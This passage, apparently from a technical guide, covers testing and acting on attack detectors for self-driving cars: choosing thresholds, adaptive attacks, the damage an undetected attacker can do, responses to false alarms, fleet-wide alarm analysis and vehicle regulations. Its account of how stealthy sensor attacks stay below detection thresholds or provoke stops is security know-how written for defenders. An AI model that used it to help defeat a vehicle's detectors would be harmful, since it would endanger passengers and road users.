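A different rule for combining alarms might have caught the attack. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second, so over 9.6 seconds a 1% false alarm rate means 96 alarms, and a 2.4% rate means 230. If samples were independent, normal driving would almost never produce more than about 130, so a stateful test that counted alarms would catch an attack that produced 230. But samples a millisecond apart are unlikely to be independent, and nobody could use a threshold that gives ten false alarms a second. A practical threshold would be looser and would leave the attacker more room to avoid detection.

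### A test procedure

The builder should choose the threshold from benign data and fix it before running any attacks. If the builder later adjusts it to catch one more attack or avoid one more false alarm, the reported rates will look better than the rates on new data.

The benign test data should come from different trips from the calibration data, so that neighbouring frames don't end up in both. The builder should also hold out whole conditions, such as all the snow driving, one town or one kind of manoeuvre, because separate trips aren't enough if they all took place in dry weather. For example, ud din and Ahmed trained their detectors on a weaving manoeuvre and a double lane change, then ran the attacks during a single lane change. PercepGuard's false positive rate rose from 5% to 17% of tracks on unfamiliar data, which is a good reason to report results for familiar and held-out conditions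 separately.

The false positive rate and the true positive rate should be reported in comparable units. The risk score that ud din and Ahmed propose shows the problem with counting individual samples. The usual scoring under ISO/SAE 21434 combines an attack's impact with its feasibility, and it gives the stealthy attack and the frozen reading the same maximum score of 5. Their score also uses the share of attacked samples that the best detector misses, which lowers the frozen reading to 2.35 and the stealthy attack only to 4.91. This is an improvement, but the frozen reading still scores fairly high because the best detector flagged only 66% of its samples, even though a car needs just one trustworthy alarm, early enough to act on. Counting whole attacks would be better, with a threshold at which few benign trips raise any alarm.

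#### Ordinary attacks, then adaptive ones

Testing should start with ordinary attacks, because there is no need for a harder test if the detector misses them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for neural networks, calls passing this first test necessary but not sufficient. Researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because its settings are wrong for that defence.

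*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the designer has fully specified the defence. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester has to build a new attack. The paper also recommends reporting the result of the best attack on each test case. Suppose one attack evades a detector only by day and another only at night. The detector may catch each attack half the time, but it never catches an attacker who uses the first by day and the second at night.

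Designers often test their own defences too weakly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that testers have to tune the attack to each defence by hand. In driving, *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found adaptive tests for only three of eight defences. Adaptive attacks can greatly reduce detection rates. PercepGuard caught nearly all ordinary patches, but only 42% of adaptive ones when the attacker could alter over half of the picture.

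#### Time to detection and time to harm

For each attack, the tester should record when the alarm comes and when it would be too late to act. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs about 19 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 1.4 seconds.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) reports average detection delays of 0.35 seconds for attacks on a robot's sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on its actuators. Most of the delay came from waiting for several suspicious readings, which keeps brief faults from raising alarms. Either delay would be short enough to protect the pedestrian, but the 49-frame wait in the earlier example, which takes 3.3 seconds, would be too long. An alarm that late would still count as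 a success in an ordinary true positive rate.

An average delay can also hide the most dangerous attacks. When LD3 raised its alarms, the average position error was below 0.5 metres on every drive. But Shen and colleagues report that in two highway attacks, the error grew so fast between checks that by the time of the alarm it was close to 0.7 metres, the point at which the car touches the lane line. A better measure is the share of attacks that the detector catches while the car can still avoid harm.

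#### Letting the car respond

The tester should run these attacks in a closed loop, where the driving software controls the car and the car's movement changes what the sensors record next. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks that hide objects, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation in a closed loop. Attacks designed around the whole driving system were much more effective. The 2022 survey cites an estimate that even a 98% success rate against the camera's object detector may not be enough to affect tracking. Only 16 of the 63 works it covers tested the whole system.

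A detector can therefore have a high true positive rate on attacks that would have done no harm. It can also miss harmful attacks, since RoboTack caused crashes with errors that looked like noise. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little research on why some attacks do not cause a system failure, although knowing this would help defenders decide what to monitor.

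Tracing an attack to its consequences requires a test record that links them. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation for cars that exchange messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Its framework contains 76 attack profiles, and its dataset connects attacked messages to the software's decisions and the traffic outcomes. A test of an intrusion detector needs the same record with the alarm times added.

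### The largest undetected deviation

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends measuring cumulative harm under adaptive attackers instead of relying on static test sets. Industrial security already has such a metric, from *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues first falsified an acidity sensor, tampered with a pump and launched several random attacks in a room-sized water treatment plant. A stateful test caught every attack, so an ordinary evaluation would have reported 100% detection. But an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can keep every attack below the threshold, so the detection rate becomes 0% by definition, and neither figure helps a builder choose between two detectors.

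Their metric replaces the detection rate with the damage that an undetected attack can do. For each threshold, the tester calculates

expected time between false alarms = length of the attack-free recording / number of false alarms

undetected damage = largest deviation without an alarm / duration of the attack

The time between false alarms goes on the horizontal axis, and the damage an undetected attacker can do goes on the vertical axis. The tester designs a new attack for each threshold, as an attacker would, whereas an ordinary ROC curve uses the same attacks at every threshold. If one detector's curve lies below another's, undetected attackers can do less damage for the same frequency of false alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms rather than their rate because stateful tests can take varying numbers of readings to decide, and because "one false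 alarm an hour" is easier to interpret than a small percentage.

They used the metric to compare stateless and stateful tests in three settings.

| Setting | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water treatment testbed | False water-level readings, in 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes | With the stateless test, the tank could overflow unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. The stateful test prevented overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes. |
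| Recordings from a large US water facility | Calculated false readings lasting 10 minutes | The stateful test allowed smaller deviations. |
| Simulated power grid | Tampered control signals | The stateful test allowed smaller deviations, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every 2.4 seconds or so. |

The CUSUM has the advantage because it accumulates deviations across readings. Over a long attack, an attacker who wants to stay undetected can add little more than the CUSUM's allowance per reading, whereas a stateless test lets them add up to its full threshold each time.

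The direction of this result is convincing because it holds in three very different settings. The figure of 170 minutes is much less certain, because the eight-hour attack-free recording must have contained only about three false alarms. If alarms occur independently, that count is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours between alarms.

The curve also depends on the rest of the system. In the acidity tests, an undetected attacker took less than three minutes to reach a dangerous level against a linear model, and more than five against a more accurate nonlinear one. In the simulated grid, a controller that corrected accumulated errors brought the frequency back to normal despite the tampered signals, although the temporary deviation could be large. The controller did not do this when the sensor readings were false. A builder should therefore test with the car's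 real controller and report both the largest deviation and the final one.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests randomizing the detector's threshold periodically, so that it limits false alarms in some periods and stealthy attacks in others. A fair test would use an attacker who knows the range of thresholds but not the current one.

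#### Applying the metric to a lane

For a car's position in its lane, the vertical axis could be the largest sideways error that an attack can hold for ten seconds without raising an alarm. Suppose a detector compares two measurements of that position 20 times a second, and they normally differ by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The table compares a stateless test with two signed CUSUMs, each with an allowance of half a standard deviation. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

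| Average time between false alarms | Undetected error, stateless test | Undetected error, signed CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 1 hour | 43 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 1,000 hours | 57 cm | 5.8 cm |

The CUSUMs look far better here, and reducing their false alarms barely weakens them. An attack lasting only one second could use a larger error against them, about 13 centimetres in the last row.

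Real lane measurements would give a less favourable curve, because natural errors persist. LD3's CUSUM has to ignore disagreements of up to 0.6 metres, so an attacker could maintain one of that size indefinitely. A stateless threshold of 0.7 metres would allow only slightly more, so the CUSUM's memory loses most of its benefit. A builder who assumed independent noise instead of plotting the curve from real drives would expect about ten times as much protection.

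### Evidence per unit of harm

Detectors that compare many sources are harder to test, because an attacker might falsify any combination of them. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, proposed a score in October 2026 for deciding which combinations to test first. They call it the task-conditioned visibility margin. It is the least evidence that an attack must leave in the detector's residuals for each unit of harm:

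Γ = minimum of ‖J b‖ over all changes b for which u · b = 1

Here b lists the small changes the attacker makes to the sources they control. The matrix J converts b into the resulting changes in the residuals, and ‖J b‖ is the size of those changes relative to normal noise. The vector u gives the harm that each change does to a later task, such as estimating the car's position, so u · b = 1 fixes the total harm at one unit. A small Γ means that an attack can do harm while hardly changing the residuals. If Γ is zero, the detector is "blind to first order", meaning that some small change does harm but, in a linear approximation, leaves the residuals unchanged.

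Chebolu and colleagues give an example with two directions of change. One unit of change in the first direction changes the residuals by 1, and one unit in the second changes them by ε, a number between 0 and 1. Γ is 1 if only the first direction harms the task, and ε if only the second does. With ε = 0.01, the second attack does the same harm while changing the residuals by a hundredth as much. The detector is the same in both cases, so its margin has to be calculated separately for each task.

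The formula also applies to a check like LD3's. Suppose the car steers by the fused position, and the detector measures the disagreement between that position and the lane lines in metres, without scaling for noise. If an attacker shifts only the fused position by 1 metre, the disagreement grows by 1 metre and Γ is 1. If the attacker can shift the fused position and the lane lines together, the disagreement doesn't change and Γ is 0.

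#### Results from a hydraulic rig and farms

The published results come from industrial and agricultural data, not from driving. The main test used a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, and the tasks were to judge the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector had a false positive rate of 3.18% on the test data and flagged 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions. Chebolu and colleagues then audited subsets of one to four channels and found that the detector was blind to first order on 64.7% of the task-subset pairs.

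Part of this contrast comes from the number of channels, since the random corruptions changed one and most of the audited subsets contained three or four. First-order blindness doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a change large enough to matter may still raise an alarm. The researchers therefore ran full attacks on separate cases. Among the ten cases that the margin ranked as most vulnerable, a median of four attacks caused a falsely reassuring result without an alarm. Random selection found none, and ranking by closeness to the alarm threshold found two. Ranking by the task's sensitivity alone also found four, so the margin was no better at finding failures than this simpler score. Unlike that score, the margin also shows which changes the detector monitors poorly.

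That information can point to a remedy. A version of the hydraulic detector that kept all 85 residual quantities instead of eight had no blind pairs. In the crop data, a linear detector had harmful blind spots on six of 31 combinations of sources. Adding a direct check on fertilizer reduced these to two, and a further check on planted area removed those two. These figures don't apply to cars, but a builder could calculate the margin for a driving detector, with lane position or stopping distance as the task, and then test the weakest combinations in a closed loop.

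### Reading a reported result

The 3/*n* rule gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, for a test with no errors. With one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. PercepGuard missed two of 45 attacks in its physical tests, so its true miss rate for such attacks could be as high as about 14%. For small samples, the exact limit after no errors is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Shen and colleagues ran LD3 against the attack three times at each speed in the parking lot, and LD3 succeeded every time. Three runs are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 63% at any one speed, and that limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

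#### Scores averaged over thresholds

The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that no car could use. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every benign frame, and gives the other 10% scores no different from those of benign frames. Its AUC is 0.95, and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A second detector scores every attack above 98% of benign frames but below the remaining 2%. Its AUC is higher, at 0.98, but it can't catch any attacks until its false positive rate reaches 2% of frames, or 1,080 false alarms an hour at 15 frames a second.

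A paper should therefore give the true positive rate at a false positive rate that a car could tolerate. If the test has too little benign data to measure such a low rate, the paper should say so. Even then, the result covers only the attacks tested, and an adaptive attacker would choose a different attack for that threshold.

#### Missing noise in simulation

Simulations let testers measure the damage from attacks that would be dangerous on a road, but they are much less useful for measuring false alarms. Urbina and colleagues rate simulation as the best source for attack damage and the worst for false alarms, and real operating data as the reverse. A physical testbed is partly suitable for both, but Urbina and colleagues couldn't test stealthy attacks on their plant's pumps because rapid switching would have damaged the equipment.

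The simulation by ud din and Ahmed has the same limits. It used Gaussian noise and a simple steering model of a 380-kilogram vehicle at 20 km/h. It shows that a stealthy attack can work under those conditions, but its 1% false alarm rate is weak evidence of how often potholes, worn lane markings or a dirty camera would cause false alarms. Simulated attackers may also have better aim and timing than real ones, which can make the damage look too large.

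A builder can combine the methods by measuring false alarms on road recordings and damage in a closed-loop simulation, then repeating a few attacks on a test track. A real self-driving vehicle costs about $250,000, according to the 2022 survey, so most academic groups can't rely on track tests alone. *MetAdv* (2025) describes an intermediate option, a platform that can run tests in software alone or connect the simulator to real hardware or a real vehicle.

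### A checklist for published detectors

The most useful figure to look for in a paper is how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, because a designer can't improve it by choosing easier attacks. The table lists other questions to ask and the answers that should cause doubt.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| How much harm can an undetected attacker do? | The paper gives only a detection rate or an AUC. |
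| When did the designers choose the threshold? | They chose it after seeing the test attacks, or on the same drives. |
| Which conditions did they hold out? | The test data come from the same roads, weather and manoeuvres as the calibration data. |
| What does the false positive rate count? | There is no unit, or the paper counts false alarms by frame and detections by whole attack. |
| How many false alarms would a car have in an hour? | The paper reports results only at rates such as 1% or 5% of frames. |
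| How many independent trials were there? | A perfect score comes from thousands of frames but only a few drives. |
| What did the attacker know? | The designers tried only existing attacks, or used one adaptive attack with little tuning. |
| Did the alarm come in time? | The paper gives an average delay but not the time left to prevent harm. |
| Did the driving software control the car? | The designers tested only on recorded images or sensor readings. |
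| Where did the benign noise come from? | The data are simulated, or contain no dirty lenses, bad weather or sensor failures. |
| Who set up the competing detectors? | The designers of the new detector rebuilt the older ones and may have tuned them less carefully. |

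## Acting on an alarm that may be noise

A car usually has only a second or two to respond to an alarm, too little time for anyone to check whether the attack is real. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Braking hard at every alarm will cause accidents on ordinary drives, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The builder can prepare several responses, so that the car takes minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and drastic ones only when the evidence is strong or the danger is close.

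### What each response costs

The table lists the responses roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of delay if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Log the data | Storage and an analyst's time | The car may overwrite the evidence |
| Distrust one sensor | Less accurate perception | False readings keep shifting the car's estimates |
| Slow down | Lost time | The car uses up its stopping room |
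| Widen safety margins | Hesitation at junctions and around parked cars | The car may pass too close to an object whose position is wrong |
| Hand over to a backup controller | Simpler, slower driving | Corrupted software keeps steering |
| Stop in lane | Blocked traffic, stranded passengers, a risk of a rear-end collision | The car may leave its lane first |
| Brake hard | Possible injuries in the car, a higher risk of a rear-end collision | The car hits the obstacle at a higher speed |

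The order changes with the situation. Stopping in lane does little harm on an empty street, but on a motorway at night it may be worse than a moment of hard braking. Distrusting a sensor does little harm only if the car picks the right one. When the satellite receiver and the lidar disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is faulty, and FusionRipper succeeds partly because the car's filter rejects the correct lidar data.

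Slowing down also gives the detector more time. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a hidden pedestrian 40 metres away had to start braking hard within 1.4 seconds. If it first slows gently to 10 metres per second, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it can wait 2.7 seconds before braking hard. The detector gets almost twice as many frames, and if the alarm proves false, the car has lost only a few seconds.

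### Comparing expected costs

If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, the expected cost of a response is

expected cost = p × cost if real + (1 − p) × cost if false

The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units. Here *p* is the chance that a PercepGuard alarm is real, and its three values assume that 1 track in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 is under attack.

| Response | Cost if false | Cost if real | Expected cost, p = 0.002% | Expected cost, p = 0.2% | Expected cost, p = 17% |
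|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and drive on | 0 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,700 |
| Slow down | 1 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 9 | 681 |
| Brake hard | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 102 | 253 |

Logging has the lowest expected loss at the lowest probability of an attack, slowing down at the middle one, and braking hard at the highest. The best response changes at about 0.017% and 3.2%. If the builder has overestimated the loss from a real attack tenfold for every response, those thresholds rise to 0.17% and 25%.

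For the immediate response, however, *p* should be the probability of danger, not of an attack. Suppose the lidar shows a pedestrian in the road and the camera's object detector doesn't. An attack may be very unlikely, but the chance that somebody is really there could easily be 5%. At 5%, the expected loss is 145 for braking hard, 201 for slowing down and 500 for driving on. If the builder used the probability of an attack instead, the car would drive on.

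### Waiting for an obstacle to persist

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measures how object detection errors affect a car's safety controllers. The researchers simulated an emergency brake that acts when the estimated time to a collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and a cruise control that stays at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. These controllers drove the simulated car throughout. The researchers made vehicles vanish, appear, flicker or seem nearer or farther than they were by putting the errors that lidar attacks cause into the object detector's output, without reproducing the physical attacks.

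A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 38.7% of those runs, the headway then fell below 1.2 seconds, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames before the brake could act reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Most of the false obstacles that had caused braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so the rule filtered out many of them. An attacker who knows the rule could make the false obstacle last longer.

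The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. Ganiuly and colleagues don't report this delay or the frame rate, but at ten frames a second the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. If it had just enough room to stop at 6 metres per second squared, it now hits the obstacle at

√(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 metres per second

or about 22 km/h. This matters mainly for objects that appear suddenly, because the car has usually seen others for many frames before it needs to brake. Flickering objects are another problem. If the object detector finds an obstacle in only half of the frames, at random, it takes 14 frames on average to get three detections in a row. The car could avoid much of this delay by braking gently at the first detection and hard only after the third.

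Vanishing vehicles were more dangerous than false ones. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision, partly because the emergency brake treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced this to 9.4% and lengthened the average journey by 6.8%. This safeguard responds to flicker whatever the cause, so the car doesn't have to tell an attack from noise. But the study doesn't measure how often natural flicker would slow the car on ordinary drives.

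The exact percentages deserve some caution. In runs without added errors, the emergency brake activated 6.1% of the time, yet the shortest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, well above the brake's 1.2-second threshold. These figures are consistent only if the car sometimes perceived a shorter time to collision than the true one.

### Finding the affected sensor

If the car can identify which sensor is wrong, it can stop using that one and keep the rest. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presents DeLorean, a system that does this for drones and small rovers. After an alarm, DeLorean checks whether the changes in each measured quantity, such as position or turning rate, exceed their normal range. It then identifies the suspect sensors using a factor graph, a statistical model that connects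 errors over several time steps with the sensors that could have caused them. DeLorean drops those sensors and replaces their readings with estimates from earlier, trusted data.

In simulation, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average. Three simpler methods, which compared the latest residuals with a threshold, were correct in 56% to 62.5% of cases. The benefit was largest when most sensors still worked.

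| Sensor types under attack | DeLorean: successful missions | DeLorean: added journey time | Distrusting every sensor: successful missions | Distrusting every sensor: added journey time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.4% | 90% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 7.8% | 84% | 14.5% |
| 5 (all) | 82% | 12.6% | 82% | 12.6% |

Diagnosis can also cancel a false alarm. The researchers flew a simulated drone in a 15 km/h wind with no attack. DeLorean wrongly diagnosed a sensor as under attack in 5% of missions, while the simpler methods did so in 15% to 20%. But each method flew only 20 missions, so 5% is a single mission, and the true rate could be as high as 22%. Needless recovery lengthened missions by about 1% with DeLorean and by more than 10% with the other methods.

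DeLorean identifies which sensor is producing errors but not why, since a satellite receiver that breaks by itself can produce the same errors as one under attack. DeLorean also needs a history of uncorrupted sensor data, and stealthy attacks on the satellite position went unnoticed for about 15 to 18 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers up to 270 metres in that time, so it would need other reliable sensors to estimate its current position from an old one.

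### Recovering without stopping

In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained a neural network in simulation to control a vehicle whose sensors are under attack. They rewarded it for obeying the vehicle's operating rules, such as staying 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area. They preferred a version that takes control only after an alarm, because it learned four times as fast as one that always drives and brought vehicles back to safety three times as fast.

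SpecGuard recovered 92.1% of simulated vehicles from obvious attacks and 90.4% from stealthy ones. No vehicle collided with anything, even when recovery failed. The researchers also deliberately triggered false alarms in 500 simulated missions without an attack, and SpecGuard broke none of the rules. This matters as much as the recovery rate, because a backup that drives safely after a false alarm lets the builder use a more sensitive detector.

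In the same comparison, DeLorean succeeded only about 46% of the time, although its designers had reported 93%. The two papers share authors, so a rival team's careless setup is unlikely to explain the gap. The later tests included obstacles, which DeLorean's original tests had left out. A recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the test course.

Neither system is ready to help a car recover from an attack. In SpecGuard's tests, a recovery counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its destination, a distance wider than a traffic lane. The tests covered attacks on one sensor at a time and excluded attacks on lidar, radar and the object detectors used in cars. Both methods reconstruct the vehicle's own position and motion, and old data can't reveal a pedestrian the car has never detected.

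If its software is corrupted, the car can switch to a clean copy. Tsai and colleagues tested this on their model car by running their fingerprint check on its perception files. In one run, the car detected altered files after 0.030 seconds and restored the originals 0.002 seconds later. In a separate run, it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. But the car ran the check every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so an alteration made just after a check could go undetected for most of an interval.

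A broader design keeps a complete backup controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the main one threatens safety. The backup needs its own trustworthy inputs, because if it receives the same object list as the main controller and a pedestrian is missing from that list, it will also drive on.

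### When the cause matters

If the camera loses a pedestrian whom the lidar still shows, the car should slow down whether the cause is glare or an attack. The cause matters afterwards, when the operator decides what to fix. A technician can clean a dirty lens, and engineers can retrain an object detector that misses people in unusual clothes. After an attack, the operator also has to preserve the data, warn other cars, inspect the site and fix the vulnerability the attacker used. An operator who mistakes an attack for dirt will clean the lens and send the car back to where it was attacked.

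Sometimes the right immediate response also depends on the cause. Switching cameras avoids glare on one of them, but an attacker may have prepared for the switch. Stopping may also be what the attacker wants. Dash and colleagues note this about drones, whose usual emergency response is to land, possibly within the attacker's reach. An operator of driverless taxis should consider the same risk when a car stops with passengers inside.

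### An attacker who wants the alarm

A stealthy attacker has to keep errors below the threshold, but an attacker who wants to stop the car only has to exceed it. If a residual normally varies by 0.1 metres and the threshold is three times that, any disturbance above 0.3 metres will trigger an alarm. A tighter threshold leaves less room for stealthy attacks but makes alarms easier to trigger.

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested whether small changes to benign messages on a car's internal network can cause false alarms. They trained five classifiers on traffic from a real vehicle, then changed the value of each byte in a message (0 to 255) by at most 1 or 5. In the worst test, a neural network that had flagged none of the original benign messages flagged 746 of the altered ones, or 1.8%. Missed attacks were a much larger problem. In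 a test with false reversing-light messages, the number of malicious messages a decision tree missed rose from 273 to 14,433, or 95% of the altered ones.

Hossain and Moriano conclude that the detectors resist provoked false alarms. Whether that holds for a car depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If one flagged message is enough to stop it, an attacker who alters 1,000 messages can expect about 18 of them to be flagged at the worst-case rate. The limit on the size of the changes also makes provoking an alarm look harder than it is, since an attacker who wants an alarm has no reason to keep the changes small.

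A low false positive rate does not protect against an attacker who sets off alarms on purpose, because it describes only drives without an attacker. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives ten hours a day, and each car stops in its lane after every alarm. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the fleet makes ten needless stops a day, spread over a whole city. One attacker at a junction that 200 of the cars pass each day could cause up to 200 stops in the same place. The detector would be correct each time that the data was being manipulated, but stopping the cars would cause the harm.

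The builder should therefore compare what an attacker can achieve with and without the detector. RoboTack could already force emergency braking by making a parked vehicle seem to enter the lane, so a detector that stops the car adds little to that attacker's power. But if a bright light degrades one camera and the car could continue safely with its lidar, a detector that stops the car blocks the road when the light alone would not have.

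Making the detector less sensitive would let stealthy attacks go undetected again, so it is better to change how the car responds to an alarm. After a single weak signal, the car can log the event and slow down modestly. It should stop only if there is an immediate danger or a second signal that the same disturbance can't easily affect, and it should look for a place to stop outside the traffic lane. It should also resume normal driving once the evidence has gone. Otherwise a brief disturbance can disable the car for hours, and repeated false alarms may lead the operator to switch the detector off.

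### Comparing alarms across a fleet

One car's alarm may be impossible to explain, while a hundred cars' alarms often show a pattern.

| Pattern | Possible natural cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| One car, in many places | A damaged or misaligned sensor | Tampering with that car |
| Many cars, in one place at certain times | Low sun | An attacker who comes and goes |
| Many cars, in one place from a certain date | Roadworks or a new reflective surface | An altered road sign |
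| Many cars, in many places, with the same software version | A faulty update | Tampering with the update |

Each pattern still has two explanations, but the operator can use it to decide where to look. An inspector can visit a junction, and an engineer can replay the recordings through the previous software version.

The operator also has to allow for coincidence. If 200 cars pass a junction each day and one pass in 1,000 causes a false alarm, the junction averages one false alarm every five days. Five or more in a day would happen by chance on about 1 day in 440,000. But an operator monitoring 10,000 such junctions should expect about eight of these clusters a year, even if false alarms are independent. Shared causes such as low sun will add many more.

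Pooling data from many cars can also reveal attacks too weak for one car to detect. Suppose an attack on a fixed landmark shifts every car's position residual by a fifth of its usual standard deviation. Noise hides the shift in a single pass. The average over 225 independent passes has a standard error of one-fifteenth of that standard deviation, so the shift is three times the standard error. An outdated map could cause the same shift, so the operator should check the map before suspecting an attack.

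Tsai and colleagues note that direct comparison between vehicles fails when no other vehicle is within radio range. A central server avoids this problem but will usually respond too late for the car that raised the alarm. It can still help later cars by raising the assumed probability of an attack at that place. A person should review any decision to close a junction to the whole fleet, or an attacker could close it by provoking a few alarms.

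### What the rules require

Separate rules require monitoring for attacks and for natural failures. UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, covers attacks in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which incorporates amendments up to January 2025. The regulation requires manufacturers to detect and respond to attacks, and to keep data that allow investigators to analyse both attempted and successful ones. Monitoring must be continual, include vehicles already on the road and use their data and logs, while respecting owners' and drivers' privacy. Manufacturers must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system.

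These requirements set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. They require manufacturers to mitigate threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which gives detector builders little guidance on what a car should do in the next second. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the changes under discussion in September 2026 concerned other matters, such as vehicles built in several stages and separate approval of components.

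ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as those caused by an object detector that isn't good enough for fog. According to its abstract, it gives guidance on design, testing and activities while vehicles are in operation (ISO, 2022). Its chapter on operation covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. The draft included an example of how to define an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency brakes (ISO, 2021), and the same question applies to a car that brakes after an intrusion alarm. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and its stated scope excludes both cybersecurity threats and the electronic faults covered by ISO 26262.

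New rules for automated driving will also require manufacturers to monitor and report how automated vehicles perform on real roads (UN News, 2026), a duty that depends less on the cause. UN members adopted the rules in June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

When an alarm sounds over a missed pedestrian, the manufacturer doesn't yet know which rule applies. ISO 26262 covers a broken camera, ISO 21448 a weak object detector, and Regulation 155 a manipulated image. The safety and security teams should therefore work from the same log. Otherwise, the safety team could close a successful stealthy attack as an ordinary misdetection without the security team seeing it. The attack would then be missing from the yearly report and might enter the benign record used to set the next threshold.
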